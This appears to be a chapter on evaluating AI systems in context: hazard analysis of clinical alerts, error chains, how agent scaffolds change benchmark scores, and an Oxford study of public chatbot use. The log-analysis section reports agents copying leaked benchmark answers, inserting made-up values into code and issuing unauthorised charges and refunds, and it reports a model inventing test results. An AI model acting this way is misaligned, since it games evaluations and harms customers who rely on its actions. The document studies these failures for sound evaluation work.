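Many safety analyses start by listing parts that might fail. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which also covers unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, applied it to clinical alerts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). These alerts come from written rules, not from a learned model. For a warning about conflicting drugs, the analysis has four steps:

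1. Define the losses and hazards. One loss is serious harm to a patient. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a patient receiving care below an acceptable standard.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part and what feedback comes back. At the VA, a council of clinicians requests rules, an IT team writes them, the software issues alerts and a clinician orders treatment. Complaints and counts of ignored alerts flow in the other direction.
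3. List the unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because it is absent, because it is present, because its timing or order is wrong, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. A drug warning might fail to appear, appear for a harmless combination, or appear after the patient has taken the drugs.
4. Work out scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen.

*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which no part is broken. A clinician orders two conflicting drugs in the same session. The software has accurate data on both orders and on the conflict, but its designers programmed it to compare each new drug only with drugs already in the patient's chart. It therefore never compares the two new drugs and gives no warning. A test that put one drug in the chart and then ordered the other would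 pass. A test that ordered both at once would reveal the gap, but only if someone thought to run it.

Other scenarios involve the connections between organizations. An outside clinic may use a different code for a drug, so the drug appears in the chart but does not trigger the rule. Changes to order names or codes can also break rules supplied by the software vendor. The VA has about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them, who usually learn of a broken rule only if a clinician reports it. Thomas and colleagues also cite a 2016 survey by Wright and colleagues, in which 93% of chief medical information officers had seen at least one malfunction of their decision support software in the previous year. User reports were the most common way of finding malfunctions, at 83%, compared with 31% for ongoing testing.

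Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons their method found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. However, they are advocates of the method, and a longer list of scenarios is not always more useful. The method also doesn't estimate how often each scenario occurs, and Thomas and colleagues caution that their own lists are incomplete. The method works best for choosing test cases, which evaluators then have to run.

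### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a workflow has five steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and the result is right only if every step is right. If the steps fail independently, their success rates multiply:

P(all steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a workflow has five independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time, all five succeed about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). With 20 steps, the figure falls to 67%. For all five steps to succeed 98% of the time, each would need a success rate of about 99.6%.

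Leveson and Thomas list the assumptions behind calculations of this kind. The parts must operate independently and behave the same in the whole system as they do alone. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and evaluators must be able to understand the interactions by looking at two parts at a time. Workflows that include people and AI rarely meet all these conditions.

Errors often occur together; an illegible note, for example, might cause all five steps to fail. The whole chain would be right 98% of the time if all the errors fell on the same 2% of cases, and 90% of the time if no two errors fell on the same case. As long as each step keeps its 98% success rate inside the chain, the chain's success rate must lie within this range, and the estimate that assumes independent errors is close to the bottom of it.

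Backups are less effective when they share errors. Two units that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. If they share a design fault, as Ariane's two inertial units did, they can fail together once in 1,000 uses. Using one language model to check another raises the same concern, since the two may make similar mistakes.

A workflow can also recover from errors, as when a clinician ignores a wrong warning. If a later check corrects half of each step's errors without adding new ones, each step's effective success rate rises from 98% to 99%, and the chain's rises to 95%. But a step that succeeded 98% of the time on clean test inputs may do worse on another step's output, and the chain's success rate can then fall below 90%. The chain calculation shows how small error rates add up, but it can't replace measuring the whole workflow.

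### Training code and live code

Developers often prepare a machine learning model's inputs with one program during training and another in live use, and it is easy to overlook that the two may produce different values. For example, the training program might supply blood glucose in milligrams per deciliter while a hospital's live feed uses millimoles per liter. A normal reading of 99 would reach the model as 5.5, which it would treat as dangerously low. The model and both programs could still pass their own tests. Engineers can find the mismatch by running the same raw records through both programs and comparing the results field by field.

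*The ML Test Score* (2017), a checklist by Google engineers, includes a comparison of this kind among its 28 tests of data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team's score was the lowest of its scores in the four areas, so thorough data tests could not make up for poor monitoring. The checklist predates the wide use of large language models. A clinic that rents one has no training code to compare, but it might still evaluate the model with one prompt and deploy it with another. Ordinary software faults also matter, such as the one that made AI Consult repeat alerts and the scaffold bugs that have distorted evaluations of agents.

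### The best components and a worse system

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether combining the best components produces the best system. They used 2,400 real cases from a Boston hospital, all of patients with abdominal pain caused by appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). Bedi and colleagues split diagnosis into three tasks: ordering examinations and tests, labeling laboratory results as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diagnoses.

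Bedi and colleagues set aside 20 cases for developing prompts, then ran eight language models on half of the rest. Each model did all three tasks by itself. GPT-4o scored best at ordering tests, GPT-4.1 at labeling results (85.4% accuracy), and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis (78%). They then combined these three models into a "best of breed" system and tested it, 25 other multi-agent systems, and the eight single models on the other 1,190 cases.

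| Result on 1,190 test cases | Best of breed | Best multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Stopped gathering information too early | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The best single model, at 75.6%, also beat the best-of-breed system. Yet that system labeled 85.5% of laboratory results correctly and did better than most of its rivals on cost. Its problems arose at the handoffs between models. GPT-4o sometimes stopped before ordering essential tests, especially scans for patients with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, which the rules did not allow at that stage, and made up the results. In the best multi-agent system, Gemini gathered and labeled the information and GPT-4o made the diagnosis.

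The selection method explains part of this result. Gemini scored 78% using information it had gathered itself, so the score did not show how well it could diagnose from information gathered by another model. GPT-4o ranked first on the first task by a measure that divided its coverage of recommended types of test by the number of tests it ordered. This measure favors ordering fewer tests, and across all the systems it had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). A measure of whether the next model had enough information might have selected a different model. The study therefore shows the danger of choosing parts by convenient scores, but it is weaker evidence that truly excellent parts combine badly.

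The 10-point difference probably also overstates the problem a little, because Bedi and colleagues identified the best rival by its score on the same test cases. But the best-of-breed system did poorly even without that comparison, beating only two of the 25 other multi-agent systems and one of the eight single models. Systems built from three different models tended to do worse than those that used one model at least twice, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All the cases came from one hospital, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may invent fewer results, though a buyer would still have to test the combination.

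### What an interface contract can cover

Engineers often write an interface contract, which specifies what one part must send to another. This works well for the form of a message. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the prompts required the labeling model to return each result in a standard data format, with a number and one of three words, and the information-gathering model to finish with the word "done". Software can easily check for that word, but it can't easily check whether the model has ordered enough tests to make a diagnosis possible. The content of the Mars orbiter's file also went unchecked after engineers corrected its format, but that check would have been simple because the specification named the unit.

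Some checks of meaning are practical for language models too. Software could compare every test result mentioned in a diagnosis with the patient's record and reject any that did not appear there, which would catch many invented results. Checking whether the evidence supports the diagnosis is much harder, because a complete rule for that would have to specify how to make any diagnosis. Developers train models on examples largely because nobody can write such a rule.

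Ariane's software also had an exact limit, which engineers could have calculated from the code. A language model has no such limit separating the inputs it handles correctly from the rest, and two notes with the same meaning can produce different answers. Evaluators can verify the software around the model against its requirements, but they have to estimate the model's reliability from samples. If 300 randomly chosen cases produce no serious errors, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. They need to repeat the test when the model changes, because a new version can keep the same output format but give different advice.

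A random sample of 300 may easily miss a rare combination, such as two conflicting drugs ordered in one session. Hazard analysis can help because it starts from the harm and does not need a full specification of the model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied Leveson's hazard analysis method to a linear regression, a reinforcement learning system and a generative language model, and found that its main steps needed only a few adaptations. Evaluators could use the method to choose dangerous combinations to test, and a random sample to estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use.

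## Scaffolds: how the surrounding software changes an agent's score

An agent calls its model many times during one task, and the scaffold handles everything that happens between the calls. Changing only the scaffold can leave a benchmark score almost the same or raise it by more than 30 percentage points. The size of the effect depends on the scaffolds, models and tasks compared, so a leaderboard that lists only the model omits a factor that may affect the score as much as the model does.

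### The agent loop

Suppose an agent has to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The scaffold builds the context, calls the model, runs the tool specified in the model's output, returns the result, and then either repeats the cycle or stops. A choice at any of these steps can change the outcome.

The context is all the text the model receives in one call: instructions, the task, tool descriptions and a record of earlier steps. The model remembers nothing between calls, so it can use only what the scaffold includes. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two scaffolds for testing tool use. One has a prompt of about 200 words that only sets the output format. The other has a prompt of about 2,000 words, with worked examples and a planning procedure.

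The record of an agent's earlier steps can outgrow the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Some scaffolds condense older steps to make room. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested a scaffold that does not condense them, and 11 of 45 attempts by the model Qwen3.8-27B ended because the context overflowed. With two scaffolds that do, at most one attempt ended that way.

When the scaffold calls the model, it also sends settings, such as how much the model should reason before answering. These settings can get lost. Epoch AI, a research group, found that one company hosting the open model GPT-OSS 120B did not receive the right reasoning setting from an intermediary service, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

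The model can't run anything itself. It writes a request, such as a command to install a missing library, and the scaffold has to turn that text into an action. If the request contains a stray comma, a strict scaffold records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the request and runs it. The number of tools also matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

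The scaffold then adds the tool's result to the context. Some scaffolds keep actions, results and errors in separate fields, while others combine them in one long chat, so the same model works from different information at the next step.

Finally, the scaffold either continues or stops. Most scaffolds limit the number of steps or the time, and some make the model check its work before it finishes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found that each of three scaffolds had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models tested. For example, OpenHands-SDK runs tended to use up the allowed turns, while OpenCode runs tended to go idle or run out of time. Changing the scaffold can also replace one failure with another. On one group of cases in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the model GLM acted too early 66% of the time with one scaffold and 29% with another,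 but its failures to act at all rose from 1% to 37%, so its overall failure rate barely changed.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to separate the effects of models, scaffolds and tasks. The runs cost about $40,000 and covered 9 models and 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. In earlier work, only two of these benchmarks had results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold.

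On two of the benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared a scaffold built for the benchmark's kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real software problems. On the software problems, GPT-5 scored 46% with the specialized scaffold and 12% with the general one, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 42%. Opus 4.1 therefore led GPT-5 by 8 points with the specialized scaffold and by 30 points with the general one. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

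Costs varied even more than scores. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, though their scores were only two points apart. However, according to an October 2026 notice on the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, a counting error doubled the reported costs of some models but not others. The true cost ratio could therefore be from about 5 to 18, instead of the 9 that Kapoor and colleagues report.

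Most combinations were run only once because of cost. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-5's 34-point drop is much too large to be chance, but Opus 4.1's 12-point drop could be.

### What the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for particular behaviors. People then checked samples of the flagged runs and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark, but they did not check how much the model had missed.

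Some agents found the answers instead of working them out. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, an agent came across the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark or in a paper about it. In some of these cases, the agent carried on with the task anyway. On CORE-Bench Hard, agents that could not get a paper's code to run sometimes guessed the result from prior knowledge or inserted made-up values into the code.

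Other agents did things that would have harmed a real customer. In TAU-bench Airline, which simulates an airline's customer service, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Such benchmarks usually score both a harmful mistake and a refusal as zero, although a company would much prefer the refusal.

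The logs also revealed a leak in the official TAU-bench scaffold, which took worked examples for the prompt from a file that contained test cases. Kapoor and colleagues discarded all the scores from these runs, which had cost about $1,000. Even with the leak, agents using this scaffold took the harmful actions described above.

Faults in the setup can lower scores as well. In AssistantBench, agents are supposed to leave the answer blank if they can't find it, but the scaffold's instructions were to write a reply and mark it as unsuccessful. The grader then counted some explanations of why there was no answer as wrong answers. On three benchmarks, between 40% and 56% of failed runs hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Without the obstacle, the agent might still have failed later for another reason.

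### CORE-Bench Hard: scaffold effects and grading errors

CORE-Bench Hard requires an agent to install a paper's software, run it and answer questions about the output. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, the leaderboard team measured a score of 33% with the general scaffold and 42% with CORE-Agent, the specialized one. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. He also found grading errors, and the score rose to 95% after the team corrected them.

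The leaderboard's pages for *CORE-Bench Hard*, *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* show whether older models gained from the same switch:

| Model | General scaffold | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change from CORE-Agent to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 33.3% | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 33.3% | 37.8% | 62.2% | +24.4 points |
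| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 35.6% | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | not listed | 28.9% | 46.7% | +17.8 points |

Both Sonnet models gained less than Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.1's score fell. The team reports smaller gains for the Sonnets, of 18 and 14 points, because it uses CORE-Agent runs with a higher reasoning setting. Every score in the table comes from a single run of 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, nearly four standard errors. Opus 4.1 lost four tasks, less than one standard error, so Claude Code may not really have made it worse.

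The move from 78% to 95% had nothing to do with the agent, which gave the same answers both times. The graders had accepted only a narrow range around results from three runs of their own, so they marked tiny rounding differences as errors. They had also marked down valid readings of ambiguous questions. The team regraded eight answers as correct and dropped one task because its data was no longer online. (The published counts don't quite add up. Eight more correct answers would make 43 of 44, or 98%, while the reported score corresponds to 42.)

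With the original grading for both, Claude Code scored 36 points higher than CORE-Agent. The 53-point gap between Claude Code's corrected 95% and CORE-Agent's uncorrected 42% also includes the effect of regrading. Nobody has published a regraded score for CORE-Agent. If the only errors were in those same eight answers and the dropped task, its corrected score would be between 41% and 61%, and the scaffold's effect would be between 34 and 55 points.

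The team offers two explanations for the gain. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. Both are plausible, but neither easily explains why Sonnet 4, the oldest of the four models, gained 18 points while Opus 4.1 gained nothing.

The grading errors had gone unnoticed partly because early agents were too weak to reveal them. When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored around 20%, and few got far enough to solve a task in a correct but unexpected way.

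### Why some effects are large and others small

Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on the full set of 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found that pass rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points. Only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

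METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no benefit from commercial scaffolds. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's default scaffolds, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex. One of those defaults is a simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats.

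The same model, Opus 4.5, gained 36 points on CORE-Bench Hard when Claude Code replaced CORE-Agent. The most likely reason for the contrast is that the two comparisons used different baselines. A scaffold's effect is measured against another scaffold, and METR's simple loop probably suited Opus 4.5 better than CORE-Agent did. The tasks also differed, so the comparison can't establish that the baseline was the cause.

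The range of models in a study also affects how important the scaffold looks. *ShellBench* (2026) ran 18 models with five scaffolds. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) ran 12 models with one scaffold and separately varied the scaffold while keeping the models fixed. Zhang and colleagues chose three models of similar ability and tested them with three scaffolds, from a minimal one to one with error recovery and self-checking.

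| Study | Range when the model changes | Range when the scaffold changes |
|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench*, 18 models | 47.9 points | 8.3 points |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, 12 models | 16.8 points | 4.9 to 7.2 points |
| *ShellBench*, top five models | 7.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 2.5 to 5.0 points | 8.5 to 13.0 points |

The scaffold's effect is similar in all four rows, while the model's effect varies. The model therefore matters more than the scaffold when choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but the scaffold matters at least as much when choosing among the leading models. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. Their experiment supports this for three similar models and three deliberately unequal scaffolds, which is close to the most favorable case for their argument.

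Averaging across models can hide these effects. In *ShellBench*, the average scores of the five scaffolds differed by only 2.5 points, but a typical model scored 8.3 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. Random variation between attempts would account for perhaps 3 of those points. Much of the rest must come from scaffolds helping some models and hurting others, which cancels out in the average.

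The choice of scaffold can also matter more when tasks are hard. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that, with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat another scaffold by 14 points on 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on a larger set of tasks. Long, difficult tasks give an agent more chances to run out of context or time, so it matters more how the scaffold handles those limits.

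Researchers disagree about whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. Epoch AI says the scaffold matters most for weaker models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in average scores, with a correlation of −0.76 between a model's performance and how much its score varied across seven scaffolds. But the rate at which the best model in that study earned full credit still varied by 9 points, and on CORE-Bench Hard the newest model gained the most from a change of scaffold. Stronger models may be better at earning partial credit with any scaffold but still finish the task more reliably with some scaffolds than with others.

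### Computing resources

The computer an agent runs on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold at six resource levels. At the strictest level, the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommendation. The most generous level had no limit, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

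Extra memory raised the agent's success rate by letting it use methods that had been impossible before, not only by preventing crashes. When Anthropic raised the strict limit to three times the recommendation, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not measurably change, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut these failures by only another 1.6 points, to 0.5%, while successes rose by almost 4 points. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data analysis tools, which exhausted a small memory allowance before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

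A moderate allowance therefore makes the test more reliable, while a very generous one makes it easier. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, increasing the allowance to five times the baseline raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That threshold seems a sensible minimum, although Anthropic tested only its own models.

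The service that runs the model also causes scores to vary. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned cut-off or empty answers, and that problems were more common with newly released models. It also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one.

### Why rankings can reverse

If a better scaffold raised every model's score by the same amount, the order of the models would stay the same. Rankings reverse when some models gain more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. *Harness-Bench* measures it as follows:

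Interaction = score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

The two scaffolds on Online Mind2Web give a simple example:

| | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | 38.3% |
| Average | 39.5% | 36.0% | 37.8% |

For GPT-5 with SeeAct, the interaction is 42.3 − 37.2 − 39.5 + 37.8, or 3.4 points. GPT-5 therefore scored 3.4 points higher than expected from the averages, and with Browser-Use it scored 3.4 points lower. The two models are only about 1 point apart on average, so the interaction is large enough to reverse their order. GPT-5 leads by almost 6 points with SeeAct and trails by 8 with Browser-Use. These are single runs of 300 tasks, so chance could explain part of the reversal but probably not all of it.

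Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's data to check how often models change rank when the scaffold changes. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order under a different scaffold, where 50% would mean no relationship. Rankings on SciCode, which tests scientific programming, were mostly stable. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings with CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively correlated, but that result is based on only four models. Opus 4.1 fell from first place to last, and the other three stayed in the same order in the runs with standard reasoning settings.

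When two models' scores are close, many reversals in their ranking mean little. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, each of two models on two scaffolds. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

One possible cause of real interactions is training. A company can train its model inside its own scaffold, which accustoms the model to particular tools and formats. If this were the main cause, each model should do best with its own company's scaffold, but the evidence for that is mixed. In *From Evidence to Action*, DeepSeek's model did 4.4 points better with its associated scaffold than with a neutral one, but GLM did 6.8 points worse. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compared 66 combinations, also found that a company's own scaffold had an advantage on some tasks but not others. Scaffolds may also make up for particular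 weaknesses, since a scaffold that catches a certain kind of error helps most with a model that often makes that error.

The best scaffold can also depend on what the evaluator measures. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Kimi had the best results with OpenCode but produced valid completions most reliably with Pi CLI.

### Which scaffold to test

An evaluator can use one standard scaffold for every model, the best available scaffold for each model, or the scaffold an organization plans to deploy.

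| Scaffold | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One standard scaffold | Which model does best under the same conditions? | It may suit some models better than others |
| The best available | How much can this model do with good software? | The result depends on how hard the evaluator searched |
| The one to be deployed | How well will this system work here? | The result may not apply to any other system |

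Zhu and colleagues argue for using a standard scaffold to compare models. They liken it to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare two wings in the same air even though it does not reproduce real flight. Zhang and colleagues accept this as one valid method, but point out that the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold. The leaderboard team had assumed that one scaffold would serve all models reasonably well, but after the Claude Code result it began to look for scaffolds that suit particular models.

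Testing every model with the same scaffold may lower scores only modestly if that scaffold is good. In *Harness-Bench*, choosing a separate scaffold for each model, rather than one for all, raised the share of tasks with full credit by only 2.5 to 2.7 points. The loss can be much larger when the shared scaffold suits a new model badly, as on CORE-Bench Hard.

Testing the best available scaffold makes sense when evaluating the limits of a model's ability, including whether it could do something dangerous. But choosing the highest of several scores favors lucky results. Suppose five scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50%, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest measured score will average about 53.5%. *Harness-Bench* avoided this by choosing scaffolds on one set of tasks and measuring them on another.

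A hospital or company buying a system needs results for the scaffold it will use, with the same tools, permissions, memory and time limits. Published scores can help it draw up a shortlist, but when systems score closely on another scaffold, their ranking is weak evidence of which will do better on the buyer's. Even a test on the buyer's scaffold may show only that the work passes the test's checks, not whether anyone can use it.

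### What evaluators should disclose

After the CORE-Bench result, the leaderboard team called on AI companies to name the scaffold used for every score they publish. Zhang and colleagues propose a fuller disclosure, a structured "Harness Card" that describes the running environment and its limits, the tools, the context handling, the rules for retrying and stopping, the logs, the output checks, the permissions, and the points where a person must approve an action. Permissions and approval points can affect an agent's safety as well as its score.

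For each task, Anthropic would add the resources the system guarantees and the level of resource use at which it shuts the task down. The list should also include the exact version of the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that the hosting company Together AI had replaced DeepSeek R1 with an updated version under the same name, so two evaluators could unknowingly test different models. Zhu and colleagues want standard scaffolds to carry version numbers for a similar reason.

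A card can show that two tests used different scaffolds, but not how many points the difference added or removed. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring this by running at least two models with at least two scaffolds on the same tasks and reporting how often the ranking changes. Even a complete card probably wouldn't have revealed the leak in TAU-bench, because it would have listed the benchmark's official scaffold with worked examples in the prompt, which looks normal. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak only because they examined the logs.

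## Members of the public as users

Even a complete description of the scaffold leaves out the person using the system. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms choose what to type and what to do with the answer, usually with no medical training and no clinician to correct them. A randomized study led by University of Oxford researchers measured how much this matters and is the source of the 61-point gap that Raman and colleagues cite.

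### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to act as patients. Each worked through up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The text also describes the student's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. They then chose the health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

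Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient should consider. An answer to the second question counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' combined list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

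| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

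The gap is about 61 points for naming conditions but only about 13 points for choosing a service, because the models alone chose the wrong service 44% of the time. The choice of service probably matters more to a patient's health, and a participant who followed the model's advice exactly would still often have gone to the wrong place.

### Where the right answers were lost

The models did worse in conversation with participants than alone. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Participants left about half of these correct suggestions out of their final answers. Command R+ had the lowest score alone and the highest in conversation, although the margins of error overlap. Its users still listed fewer relevant conditions than the control group.

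Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were relevant, which is only slightly better than they would have done by picking at random from the model's suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Participants added more symptoms later in 7 of these 16 conversations, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors are trained to ask about such details because patients may not know that these details matter.

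Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In another, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency line, although the participants were in the UK.

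Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages and got opposite advice. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), one reply suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, while the other correctly recommended emergency care. Only the participant told to seek emergency care had written that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, so there was some reason for the replies to differ. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs too, and a careful doctor would have asked how the headache started.

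Participants sometimes corrected a conversation that had gone wrong. One participant, given a kidney-stone scenario, steered Llama 3 away from a misreading of the symptoms and reached a correct conclusion. Thirty transcripts are enough to identify kinds of failure but too few to estimate how common each is.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without users would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly in the matching scenario. Across scenarios, exam scores and users' scores were largely unrelated.

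Noise may partly explain why the relationship is weak. Only six of the questions concerned tinnitus, for example, so one more right answer would raise a model's score on that topic by 17 percentage points. But there is also good reason to expect a weak relationship, because the writer of an exam question has already selected the important facts and put them in medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap" and argues that a model can miss an emergency before anyone has formulated the problem as a medical case.

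Simulated patients did much better than human participants on both measures in Bean and colleagues' study, even though they should resemble real users more closely than tests without a conversation do. Bean and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time.

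The simulated patients were also much more alike than people are. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did. Their scores did not show which scenarios people would find difficult, either. Bean and colleagues fitted lines that predicted the human score on each scenario from the simulated score. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. For the choice of service, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict the human ones.

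This is strong evidence against that simulator but weaker evidence against simulation in general. Bean and colleagues used one prompt and one model to play the patient, and the slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. A simulator trained on real transcripts might omit details the way people do. Its developers would still have to check it against new human participants, because people may write differently to a different chatbot.

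### Splitting the gap into steps

Raman and colleagues applied their decomposition of the gap to the Oxford data, starting with the models' score on the doctors' scenarios.

| Condition | Relevant condition named | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written scenario, single prompt | 95% | |
| Patient-written message, single prompt | 83% | −12 points |
| Patient-written messages, full conversation | 64% | −19 points |
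| The user gives the final answer | 34% | −30 points |

The first two changes concern task assumptions, namely that the benchmark's inputs and conversations resemble those in use. An evaluator can check these by comparing the benchmark with real conversations. The last change concerns an outcome assumption, that the user will adopt the model's answer. To check this, the evaluator also needs to know what the user decided after the conversation. Another outcome assumption is that a proxy outcome, such as a health worker's opinion of the advice, reflects better care. Raman and colleagues would test task assumptions first, since a sample of conversations costs less than an experiment on people's decisions.

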